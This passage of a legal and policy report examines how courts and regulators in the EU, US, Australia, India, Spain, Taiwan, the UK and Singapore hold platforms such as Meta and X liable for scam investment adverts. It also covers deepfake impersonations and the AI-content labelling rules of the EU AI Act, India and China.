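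The EU's Court of Justice has recently narrowed the exemption for providers that control what users see. A case decided on 16 June 2026 involved Coyote, a French service that relays drivers' reports of road conditions. The court ruled that a provider controls users' information, and so loses the exemption, if its algorithm decides when, how and in what order that information goes out. The provider also loses its protection against general monitoring duties, according to Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026). In July the court applied similar reasoning to gambling adverts, limiting the exemption to a "strictly technical, automated and passive activity", in the words of its press release (CJEU, 2026).

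Three months after the Coyote ruling, the regional court in Frankfurt relied on the new approach in a case about cloned advisers. Finanzfluss, a German financial education company with 1.65 million YouTube subscribers, had found adverts on Facebook and Instagram that used its name and the face of its founder, Thomas Kehl. The adverts led people into private chat groups that offered supposed investments. According to *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher* (Scheibchen, 2026), the company reported more than 1,000 adverts from over 300 accounts, and one victim told Kehl he had lost about €50,000. Finanzfluss never buys adverts, so Meta could have treated almost any advert in its name as suspect.

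In August 2024 alone, the claimants reported nearly 260 violations, and some adverts stayed up for up to 62 days. Meta replied that it had not known of individual illegal adverts. The court held that this did not matter, because Meta's automated auction determines which adverts appear and when (Nicolas, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*). It ordered Meta to stop running such adverts and to disclose what it had earned from them. Meta could pay up to €250,000 for each breach (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering its next steps (The News International, 2026, *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads*).

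Any appeal would go to Frankfurt's higher regional court, which has already ruled on a deepfake of the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen. heise online's *Doctor wins in court* reports that the court held that once Meta knows of one such fake, it must look for similar ones itself. The court could therefore uphold much of the Finanzfluss judgment on the narrower ground that Meta knew from the reports. Platforms would then avoid the broader theory that worries Schmon and Johnson, which covers ordinary ranked posts as well as adverts.

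The June ruling interprets the e-Commerce Directive, the law that preceded the DSA, as Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) notes. This is another reason to expect changes on appeal. The Court of Justice might be more generous to platforms under the DSA because it gives large platforms new duties in exchange for their protection, according to Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*.

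A Warsaw appeals court reached a similar result on narrower facts in March 2026. The businessman Rafał Brzoska and his wife, Omenaa Mensah, had sued over fake adverts for investment platforms, including deepfakes of him. Bhatia reports that the court denied Meta the liability exemption because it checks adverts before publication, approves campaigns, supplies targeting and takes payment. This reasoning would not apply to ordinary posts. But the ruling is interim and open to appeal, and it narrowed Brzoska's protection to specific infringements. A new fake showing him in handcuffs appeared in August, despite an injunction from 2024.

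These claimants are people whose identities fraudsters copied. An investor who lost money would need a different legal basis for a claim, because losing the exemption only removes a platform's defence.

### American suits

One way around Section 230 is to sue over the platform's own promises. In *Calise v. Meta*, the plaintiffs lost $49 and $31 on goods advertised on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Suit Over Scam Ads*, but the outcome will affect investors with far larger losses. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2022. An appeals court revived the contract claims in 2024 because a promise to take "appropriate action" against scam adverts would bind Meta regardless of its role as a publisher, according to California Insider's *Court rules Meta must face lawsuit over fraudulent ads*.

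In September 2025 the trial judge kept those claims but dismissed a failure-to-warn claim. In January 2026 the judge let Meta ask the appeals court whether its terms of service create an enforceable duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026). The appeal was still active in August, when consumer advocates filed NCLC's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). If the plaintiffs win, Meta could delete the promise from its terms, so this route may not protect future victims for long.

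Public authorities and consumer groups have made related claims. The brief cites a suit that the US Virgin Islands' consumer affairs department filed in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, over the gap between its public statements about safety and the scam adverts it carries. Winters, who works for the federation, says Meta has asked the court to dismiss that case, partly on the basis of Section 230.

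The other route is to argue that Meta helped make the advert. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta after fraudsters used his likeness to sell fake crypto investments. In June 2024 a federal judge in California let him try to prove that Meta was negligent, according to Stempel's *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*. The judge accepted that Meta's tools for optimising how an advert looks could contribute to its content, but did not decide whether Meta was negligent.

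### Australia and India

Australia has no general equivalent of Section 230 for such claims. Its competition regulator, the ACCC, sued Meta in March 2022 over adverts that showed well-known Australians endorsing crypto schemes. One person had lost more than A$650,000, according to Fortune's *Australian consumer watchdog sues Meta for scam crypto ads* (2022). The case now rests on 245 adverts. The regulator argues that Meta itself misled users by targeting the adverts at them without adopting reasonable safeguards. It also accuses Meta of being an accessory to the fraudsters' deception.

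In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta asked the Federal Court of Australia to strike out the regulator's claim. The judge refused and let the regulator file its amended case, three and a half years after the suit began. The hardest issue left for trial is whether Meta knew what each advert contained. The regulator does not allege that any person at Meta did. According to Bits of Blocks, it argues that Meta knew through its systems and concedes that the argument is partly novel.

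Indian courts have mostly focused on getting fakes removed. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order requiring platforms including Meta to take down deepfakes of the National Stock Exchange's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, within hours of a complaint from the exchange. The order lets the exchange report new copies directly. Because of how Section 79 defines knowledge, it would otherwise have to return to court for each one and would always be late. The order did not make the platforms pay anyone. It treats them as hosts that must obey, and leaves open whether they would lose the shield by selling space for such a video.

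### When the platform's AI rewrites the advert

Suppose a fraudster types "join my share tips group, 10% a week" into Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that generates versions of an advert. The tool adds the headline "Your retirement, sorted" and a picture of a smiling couple. Meta's system then shows the advert to people in their sixties who have been reading about pensions.

The targeting alone would not remove Meta's liability shield in the United States. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by people whose likenesses fraudsters had used to promote Chinese penny stocks. He reasoned that the fraudsters had written the false endorsements and that Meta's distribution tools were neutral. In the EU, the same targeting would count as control under the Frankfurt reasoning. In India, the targeting would mean that Meta chooses the recipients, so it would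 have to argue that it only provides access to a communication system.

In the United States, a platform may lose its protection from liability when its own AI writes part of a scam advert. On the same day, Judge Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors had clicked on adverts with fake endorsements from the television personality Kevin O'Leary and a Bank of America strategist. The investors alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the text and images. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter of the law firm Katten, the judge gave the example of a tool that receives a promise of huge weekly returns and writes new slogans around it. He regarded those slogans as Meta's creation, although the fraudster had inspired them.

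Meta's best reply is that the advert is unlawful because of the false promise of 10% a week, which the fraudster supplied, and not because of the headline "Your retirement, sorted". Correcting the spelling or brightening the photograph surely would not make Meta an author of the fraud, and a bland headline is arguably closer to those edits than to the lie. The reply fails if the tool changes the promise to "guaranteed 10% a week" or generates a fictitious adviser, because the tool would then be adding a falsehood. So in this example Meta is a seller as well as a host from the moment it accepts payment, and a co-author of whatever its AI adds, though American law may excuse additions that do not contribute to the deception.

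A platform that loses its immunity may still avoid liability. The Bouck investors also had to show that Meta knew enough to have aided the fraud. Seeborg was not persuaded by the defence that software had reviewed the adverts, since Meta had chosen to use software. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in a post on his blog, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), that the judge gave too little thought to when a machine can be said to "know" something. The ACCC faces the same problem. If Meta's system rates an advert as 90% likely to be a scam and runs it because the threshold is 95%, it is hard to argue that Meta knew nothing. But treating every score as knowledge would give platforms a reason to stop scoring adverts.

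In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the Bouck investors' case for a different reason. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars most state-law class actions that allege false statements in connection with trading in nationally listed securities. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta helped write the lies and the lies led people to buy shares, the case was a securities fraud suit, and if the lies did not matter, it failed anyway. In July another judge applied the same reasoning to investors who had bought shares in Ostin and a second company.

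Federal securities law offers these investors little. Under *Janus*, Meta would be liable for a false statement in an advert only if it had ultimate authority over the statement, and the advertiser who approved the advert more likely had that authority. Private investors also cannot sue someone for aiding a securities fraud. Victims of invented tokens, such as those in the Morocoin case, may have a better chance against a platform than people who bought real shares, because the 1998 statute covers only nationally traded securities.

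Unlike the investors, the SEC can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a securities fraud, because Congress has authorised it to do so. To sue a platform, it would still have to overcome Section 230 if the fraudster wrote the content, but probably not if the platform's AI wrote it. The SEC has not charged a platform in any of the cases described above.

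## Duties on platforms to check advertisers and repay losses

Some governments have placed duties directly on platforms, as well as relying on lawsuits by victims. Spain and Taiwan require platforms to check who is advertising. Britain is preparing to enforce a requirement that the largest platforms run adequate systems against fraudulent adverts, and Australia has passed a broader law of the same kind. Singapore's police can order a platform to take specific steps. The EU is close to adopting rules that would make platforms repay banks for some of the money the banks refund to fraud victims.

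### Spain's fine on X

Since March 2023, Spain has required websites, media outlets and social networks to confirm that firms advertising investments are authorised and do not appear on a list of illegal firms, according to The Peninsula's *X fined 5 million euros in Spain over cryptocurrency ads* (2025). The CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, enforces the rule.

In 2023 the CNMV found adverts on X for Quantum AI, an unauthorised firm marketing cryptocurrencies. The adverts used the image of the actor Antonio Resines and the newspaper El País, according to Ara's *The CNMV fines X (formerly Twitter) €5M for advertising financial scams* (2025). Such adverts imitate news stories in which celebrities claim to have made high returns.

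The CNMV sent X a request about specific adverts on 8 November 2023. On 29 October 2025, it fined X's company Twitter International €5 million, the seventh-highest fine in its records. CNMV's *Resolución de 3 de noviembre de 2025* (2025) bases the fine on Article 290 of Spain's 2023 securities markets law. The CNMV found that X had not checked whether it had authorised Quantum AI, or whether the CNMV or a foreign regulator had issued a warning about Quantum AI.

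The law treats these checks as a duty to assist the regulator, so the CNMV only had to show that X had failed to consult publicly searchable lists. It did not have to prove that X knew the adverts were fraudulent or that anyone had lost money, the points that make suits against Meta difficult. The breach concerned adverts that the CNMV had named in its request, so the case leaves open whether X would have owed a fine for adverts the regulator had not raised.

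X gave up its right to an administrative appeal, which made the fine final at that level. It could still ask Spain's National Court to review the decision.

### Taiwan's rules for every advertiser

A 2023 law in Taiwan made platforms verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators asked Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, according to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. In 2024 Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, and the new rules made the major platforms verify all their advertisers.

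The act also requires platforms to disclose who commissioned and paid for each advert. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, platforms must write a fraud prevention plan and report on it every year, and foreign platforms must appoint a legal representative in Taiwan. The representative receives legal documents, so the government does not have to serve a company abroad.

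The Ministry of Digital Affairs first fined Meta in May 2025, charging it NT$1 million (about US$33,000) for failing to disclose the advertisers behind two adverts (Taipei Times, 2025). Weeks later it fined Meta NT$15 million (about US$502,000) over 23 more cases (Taipei Times, 2025). In August it added NT$2.5 million because Meta had missed the 24-hour deadline for removing false adverts that Taipei's city government had reported.

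The ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam adverts by 96%. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, cites this figure but cautions that the ministry gave no definitions or baseline, so part of the fall may reflect changes in detection or reporting. Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Both figures could be right, because the ministry's covers only investment scams and includes the effects of its AI scanning and a public reporting portal, while Meta's covers all scam adverts.

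A licence check also stops fraudsters who can pass an identity check with a genuine passport, or by paying someone else to use theirs, because they cannot show a licence to sell investments. In 2021 Google began to accept financial adverts in Britain only if an authorised firm had issued or approved them. According to Ofcom, the FCA reported an initial fall of nearly 100% in financial scam adverts on Google. In June 2026 Google extended its financial advertiser checks to 24 more European countries, bringing the total to 42, according to PPC Land.

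Checking advertisers in one country can also move scams to others. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their adverts more often to users in other countries. According to one internal document, the harm would move along with the revenue. The fall in scam adverts in Taiwan therefore overstates what the same rule would achieve worldwide.

Fraudsters also continue to target Taiwan, where Meta removed 10.9 million scam adverts between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The ministry's priorities for 2026 include keeping removed advertisers from returning through related accounts.

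### Britain's fraudulent advertising duties

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms to use "proportionate systems and processes" against fraudulent adverts. These must be designed to prevent people from seeing the adverts, minimise the time they stay online and remove them swiftly once the platform knows about them. Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) lists the offences that make an advert fraudulent, including unauthorised financial business, illegal financial promotions and fraud by false representation.

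The duties cover social networks that recommend content by algorithm and have at least 34 million UK users, or 7 million if users can also share posts. They also cover search services with more than 7 million users. To prove a breach, Ofcom, which enforces the act, would have to show that the platform's systems were inadequate, so a single scam advert getting through is not enough.

Ofcom published draft codes of practice on 10 July 2026. Ofcom's *Consultation at a glance* sets out these measures:

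| Measures | What the platform would have to do |
|---|---|
| A1–A6: governance | Name an accountable person, write down senior responsibilities, review compliance each year, test its own controls, adopt a code of conduct and train staff |
| B1: fraud indicators | Work out which signs suggest that an advert or account is fraudulent |
| C1–C7: moderation | Review suspected adverts, remove fraudulent ones quickly, and set policies, targets, priorities, staffing and training |
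| D1–D7: complaints | Make reporting easy, act on complaints and appeals, and give bodies such as the police a dedicated channel |
| E1: advert library | Keep a library that experts can search for fraudulent adverts |
| F1: AI tools | Test its tools for generating adverts to see how fraudsters could misuse them, and fix the weaknesses |
| G1–G2: terms of service | Explain its protections clearly |
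| H1: account checks | Confirm that account holders work for whoever they advertise, keep banned advertisers out and restrict risky accounts |
| H2: financial services | Check that financial advertisers have legal permission before UK users see their adverts |
| H3–H4: account security | Protect advertisers' accounts from hijackers and let owners report a takeover |
| H5: bans | Ban advertisers who post fraudulent adverts |
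| J1–J4: account appeals | Let advertisers challenge failed checks, and correct mistakes |

H2 matters most for investment scams. If a fraudster opened an account in the name of a real wealth manager and gave the firm's genuine FCA reference number, the platform would first look the firm up in the FCA's register and compare the name, number and website. It would then send a one-time code to an email address at the firm's registered domain, which the fraudster normally cannot open. The platform would also search the FCA's Warning List, a simple check that could already catch many illegal adverts.

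Advertiser checks work only if the platform recognises that an advert is financial, because fraudsters are unlikely to declare it. Ofcom describes a Reuters test in which a reporter submitted an invented high-return investment advert to Facebook without declaring it as financial. Meta approved it in Britain but blocked it in Australia until the advertiser could prove it had a licence. Ofcom therefore expects platforms to scan every advert before it runs, and planned a separate consultation on the scanning technology for autumn 2026.

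F1 would cover tools like the one in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors alleged that Meta's AI had written parts of scam adverts. An American court can consider such a tool only after someone sues, but F1 would require the platform to look for the problem before then.

The codes would not cover a finfluencer's ordinary posts. The advertising duties apply only if the platform receives something in return for showing the advert and the advert is not ordinary user content. If a trading app pays a finfluencer directly for a mention in a video, it may well be an illegal financial promotion, but the platform has not sold an advert. A separate duty to tackle illegal posts is already in force, though it does not require the platform to check a finfluencer's authorisation before a video appears. Ofcom also cannot recommend that platforms scan private messages, so the codes could not call for scanning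 the WhatsApp group an advert leads to.

Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and it plans to publish its decisions by mid-2027 (Ofcom's *Overview*). Parliament must then approve the codes, after which Ofcom could fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The codes are recommendations, and platforms may protect users in other ways if they can show that those measures meet the duties, according to Bristows' *Key Takeaways from Ofcom’s Consultation on Fraudulent Advertising Codes of Practice*.

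Ofcom's *Annex 8* (2026) estimates that people in Britain lose £206 million to £230 million a year to fraudulent paid adverts. Including emotional harm and wider costs to society, it puts the total at £726 million to £809 million. It estimates that the codes would bring benefits of £70 million to £240 million a year, assuming they reduce the harm by 10% to 30%. That assumed reduction was chosen to be modest and is weak evidence of how well the codes will work.

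### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

The Australian parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies to prevent, detect, disrupt, respond to and report scams, and allows fines of up to A$50 million, according to Infrastructure Brief. As with the British duties, compliance depends on whether a company took reasonable steps. But the framework covers banks and telecoms companies as well as platforms, so a regulator can examine every company that a scam passed through. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties.

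The framework binds an industry only after the government designates it, and the government planned to begin with banks, telecoms and social media. Ofcom partly attributes Meta's stricter treatment of the Reuters advert to the framework. This is doubtful because Meta had already tightened its rules for Australian advertisers in late 2024, before parliament passed the law, though the expectation of a law may have prompted the change.

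### Singapore's orders

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, whose main powers took effect in 2024, lets the police order a platform to act against a particular kind of crime. In September 2025 they gave Meta until the end of the month to act against adverts, accounts and pages on Facebook that impersonated senior government officials. A company that disobeys such an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continues to disobey.

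An order is useful when the platform's own rules are too narrow, because the government's description of the problem applies instead. In 2024 the Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies, according to internal documents reported in Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, another Reuters reprint. According to a presentation, the others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

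Orders can also be quick, since the police do not need to wait for a general code. But they protect only the people they cover, so an order about government officials would not have helped a fund manager whose face appeared in a scam advert. At the end of 2025 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told Reuters that it would broaden its verification measures, including rules that require facial recognition to stop the impersonation of public figures. It had asked Meta for a formal explanation and said it would take enforcement action if Meta had broken the law.

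### The EU's payment rules and a €10,000 loss

The EU's Payment Services Regulation mainly concerns banks and other payment firms, but it would also place two duties on platforms. Major platforms and search engines would have to limit financial services adverts to companies that give them evidence of authorisation in the consumer's member state, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to repay banks that had refunded the victims.

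Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on the rules in November 2025. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules are not yet law, and platforms would have a transition period after adoption.

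Suppose Clara, a saver in Lisbon, sees an advert on a social network in which a deepfake of a famous fund manager recommends a trading platform. She transfers €10,000 from her bank account and loses it. How much the social network must pay depends on whether the bank has to refund her and whether anyone had reported the advert.

| What happened | Clara loses | Bank loses | Platform loses |
|---|---|---|---|
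| The bank ran proper fraud checks, and nobody had reported the advert | €10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The bank ran proper fraud checks, but the platform had ignored a report | €10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The bank lacked proper fraud checks, and nobody had reported the advert | €0 | €10,000 | €0 |
| The bank lacked proper fraud checks, and the platform had ignored a report | €0 | €0 | €10,000 |

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Payment Services Directive 3*, the bank is liable in the last two cases because it failed to put proper fraud prevention in place. In the last case, the bank can reclaim the refund from the platform. Freshfields describes this as a right of recourse against hosting providers that store illegal content.

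The rules are poorly suited to fraud by cloned advisers. According to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*, a bank must refund the full loss if a fraudster posed as the bank and the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Clara's fraudster posed as a fund manager, so if her bank made no mistake, it owes her nothing, and the platform has nobody to repay even if it ignored reports about the advert. Clara would have to sue the platform under national law.

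British banks have had a wider duty since October 2024. They must usually refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, including for investment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the platform that carried the advert pays nothing. Combining the British refund rule with the EU's right of recourse would protect Clara in the second case and make the platform pay.

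Under the EU rules, a platform owes a bank money only if it knew about the scam advert, so banks have a reason to report these adverts as soon as customers complain. Banks see many victims of the same scam, and have lawyers and payment records that most individual victims lack. They may therefore pursue platforms more persistently than a regulator with a small staff.

### Who enforces and who gets the money

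Spain is the only one of the six systems in the table below that relies on a securities regulator, the CNMV, to enforce the duty. The CNMV is well placed to do so because it keeps the lists that X should have checked. Other securities regulators often lack the power to enforce such a duty. Financial regulators in Hong Kong told Reuters that they could not require platforms to verify advertisers, and they settled for a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist wrote to colleagues that the charter's final wording contained no new commitments.

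| | Who enforces | What makes the platform liable | Who receives the money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Securities regulator | Failing to check authorisation and warning lists | The state | In force |
| Taiwan | Digital ministry | Failing to verify or disclose advertisers, or to remove reported adverts in time | The state | In force |
| United Kingdom | Communications regulator | Inadequate systems against fraudulent adverts | The state | Codes in draft |
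| Singapore | Police and prosecutors | Disobeying an order | The state | In force |
| EU payment rules | Banks seeking repayment | Ignoring a report about content that led to a loss the bank refunded | The bank | Awaiting final vote |
| Australia | Competition regulator, for platforms | Failing to take reasonable steps against scams | The state, and in some cases victims | Passed, but applies only to designated industries |

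Investors who answered the Quantum AI adverts received none of X's €5 million fine. Fines can still protect future investors, but only if platforms face fines large and likely enough to change what they do.

### When a fine is large enough

A platform that cared only about money would check advertisers if the expected fine was higher than the cost of checking. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The cost of checking includes the revenue lost from rejected adverts.

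If a platform earns $20 million a year from illegal investment adverts in one country, and checks would cost $1 million a year, ignoring the rules is worth $21 million a year. With a one in four chance of a fine each year, the fine must exceed $84 million for checking to be cheaper.

| Fine | When it outweighs $21 million a year |
|---|---|
| Spain's fine on X, about $5.8 million | It would take four such fines every year |
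| Singapore's maximum, S$1 million plus S$100,000 a day | After about nine months of disobeying the order |
| Taiwan's threat to Meta, $180,000 for each unverified scam advert | After 117 adverts |
| Britain's maximum, 10% of worldwide revenue, or $16 billion for a company that earns $160 billion | If the yearly chance of the full fine is above about 0.13% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If Ofcom fined the same company 0.5% of its revenue, or $800 million, the chance of a fine would need to be about 2.6% a year, which still seems achievable. Fines for each advert work well because the total grows with the number of violations. Meta's staff calculated that fines in Taiwan could exceed the company's profit there, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, so the amount a regulator collects can be a poor measure of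 how well the threat of fines works.

Worldwide, by contrast, Meta's revenue from scam adverts far exceeded the penalties it expected, according to documents reported by Gulf Times. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam adverts with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, or $7 billion a year. One document from November 2024 said that Meta's leadership had decided to tighten its checks on advertisers only in response to impending regulation. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was company policy. The documents also gave an internal limit of 0.15% of revenue on what scam enforcement could cost, which Stone said was not a hard limit.

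Another internal analysis estimated that making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, more than nine times the fines it expected. This suggests that making platforms share losses could change their behaviour more than fines do. The EU's rule would probably cost Meta far less, because a platform owes money only if it ignored a report and a bank made a refund.

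A platform can also lower the chance of punishment without checking its advertisers. When Japan was considering mandatory verification, Meta identified the words and celebrity names people used to search its public advert library. Its staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts that appeared, according to the documents in Carrier Management. Stone replied that this was not misleading because it also removed the adverts from Meta's platforms. But a regulator who judged the whole platform by those searches would have underestimated how many scam adverts it carried. Random samples of adverts, which the platform cannot predict, would give regulators a better estimate.

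### Cost, small advertisers and stolen licences

Platforms object first to the cost. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion of its 2024 revenue. Some of that revenue comes from fraud, and losing it is a weak reason to object. The rest would come from honest advertisers who did not complete the checks.

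Checking only financial advertisers (H2) would be much cheaper. Ofcom estimates that it would cost a platform at most £154,000 to set up and £22,800 a year to run, partly because only about 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 new advertising accounts on a typical platform each year belong to financial advertisers. These figures exclude the cost of technology to find undeclared financial adverts, which could well be the largest expense. A fraudster who advertises "free trading lessons" and mentions investments only in a chat group would be especially hard to detect.

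Small businesses may also struggle with the checks. Ofcom accepts that a sole trader may have no company email address and may not appear in a company register. It thinks advertisers are very unlikely to stay away because large platforms reach so many people, but some small businesses that want to advertise may still fail the checks. The proposed right of appeal is a better answer, if platforms decide appeals quickly. The objection carries less weight for investment adverts, because a firm usually has no right to advertise investments unless it has a licence or an approved advert.

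A new firm that is not itself authorised could struggle to advertise even if an authorised company has approved its advert. Ofcom would let platforms accept only authorised advertisers, so a platform could save money by rejecting every approved advert from other firms. If the large platforms all did this, the advert would be legal but the firm would have no large platform to show it on.

Clone firms would pass a check that only compared names with a register, but the one-time code in H2 would stop many of them. The FCA's automated service does not provide the email addresses in its register, so platforms would need staff to look them up, which is manageable with about 1,000 financial advertisers a year.

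If the code works, fraudsters will have more reason to hijack accounts that have already passed the checks. Ofcom recognises this risk and proposes H3 and H4 to reduce it. Meta's spokesman said verification is "not a silver bullet", and scam adverts fell by at most 29% in the company's own tests. But Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Stealing a licence or an account also takes more work than opening an account with an invented name. If a platform finds a hijacked account, it can warn the real owner and cut off the thief.

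## What laws covering AI in every sector require of fakes and advice

Laws covering AI in every sector regulate the technology itself, whereas advertiser checks apply to a scam advert whether or not it was made with AI. The European Union, India, China and South Korea now require disclosure that AI made a realistic picture, video or voice, whether it shows a fund manager or anyone else. The United Kingdom and the US federal government have no comparable statute, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images. California has passed its own law on marking AI content.

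### Marking and disclosure in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, to mark the output in a way software can read and to give people a way to check for the mark. Deployers, which use an AI system professionally, must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake. People must be able to see or hear this disclosure without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

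In a scam, the deployer is the fraudster, who is unlikely to add a label revealing the fake. The labelling duty still legally applies to most fraudsters. A company outside the EU is covered if it uses a deepfake of a celebrity in an advert shown in the Union, and posting a deepfake on the open internet can be enough. The Act exempts purely personal use, but not by people who regularly earn money from the activity. The Commission treats deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as exempt, so the exemption might protect a prankster who posts a fake results announcement without trading.

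The Commission also defines "deep fake" more broadly than usual, to include realistic depictions of people who don't exist but plausibly could. An AI-generated finfluencer would need a label even if it resembles no real person. A licensed adviser's AI double would need one too, since one of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. Honest firms will probably do most of this labelling.

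The rules for text are looser. Deployers must disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which can include investor information in a listed company's reports. They need not do so if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Messages in a small, closed chat group do not count as published. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. That rule covers only direct interaction, so it probably does not apply if the "assistant" in a WhatsApp investment club is a person who reviews and sends replies drafted by a language model.

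Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, even if they are still circulating.

Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, which helps shell companies. If a shell took in $12.5 million in one year (the total alleged in Cryptoaiml) and the authority counted that as turnover, the maximum fine would be about $375,000. The fraud laws would still apply, with or without a label.

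### Investment advice is not on the high-risk list

Apart from its outright bans, the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. *Annex III* lists two financial uses as high-risk: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It does not list investment advice, so a robo-adviser is not high-risk even if it puts a pensioner's savings into one volatile share.

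An advice tool can still be high-risk because of its other functions. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a broad-purpose system with one high-risk use is high-risk as a whole, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. A bank's assistant that recommended funds would be high-risk if it also scored loan applications. The duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months.

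The list also limits what financial supervisors do under the EU AI Act. *Article 74* makes the authority that supervises a financial firm responsible for enforcing the Act's rules on high-risk systems that the firm uses directly in its financial services. *Recital 158*, which explains this role, names laws on banking, credit and insurance but not the investment services law, MiFID II. Investment advice is not high-risk, so Article 74 gives securities regulators no new power over it. They still supervise a licensed firm's AI advice under MiFID II.

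The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as general-purpose chatbots, and AI built into the largest online platforms. If a saver in Lisbon asked such a chatbot where to invest €20,000, the AI Office could check whether the chatbot had identified itself as AI, as Article 50 requires, but that article does not cover whether the recommendation suited her.

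### India, China and South Korea

India places most of the duties on platforms. Its rules on "synthetically generated information" took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover audio and visual content but not text alone, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). They require provenance data (a record of where a file came from) and oblige platforms to detect and block unlawful fakes and label lawful ones (Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026)). Social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use tools to verify the answer, BestMediaInfo's *Govt notifies AI content rules* (2026) reports. DW adds that nobody may suppress or remove the labels.

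Platforms must follow these rules, including the three-hour deadline for obeying removal orders, to keep their safe harbour under Section 79, according to Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* (2026). A platform that breaks them therefore loses a legal defence but does not automatically owe a fine.

China imposes duties on almost everyone who handles AI-generated content. Under measures in force since 1 September 2025, a service that generates realistic content must add a label people can see or hear, and write a hidden record identifying the service into the file's metadata (information stored with the file). Platforms must check for this record and label the post as AI-generated if they find it. If there is no record but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither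 a record nor a declaration but the platform finds traces of AI generation, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content.

China's labelling measures require users to declare AI content when they post it and forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge a label. A service may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months, which could help police trace a fraudster. The measures set no fines and refer to the penalties in existing laws.

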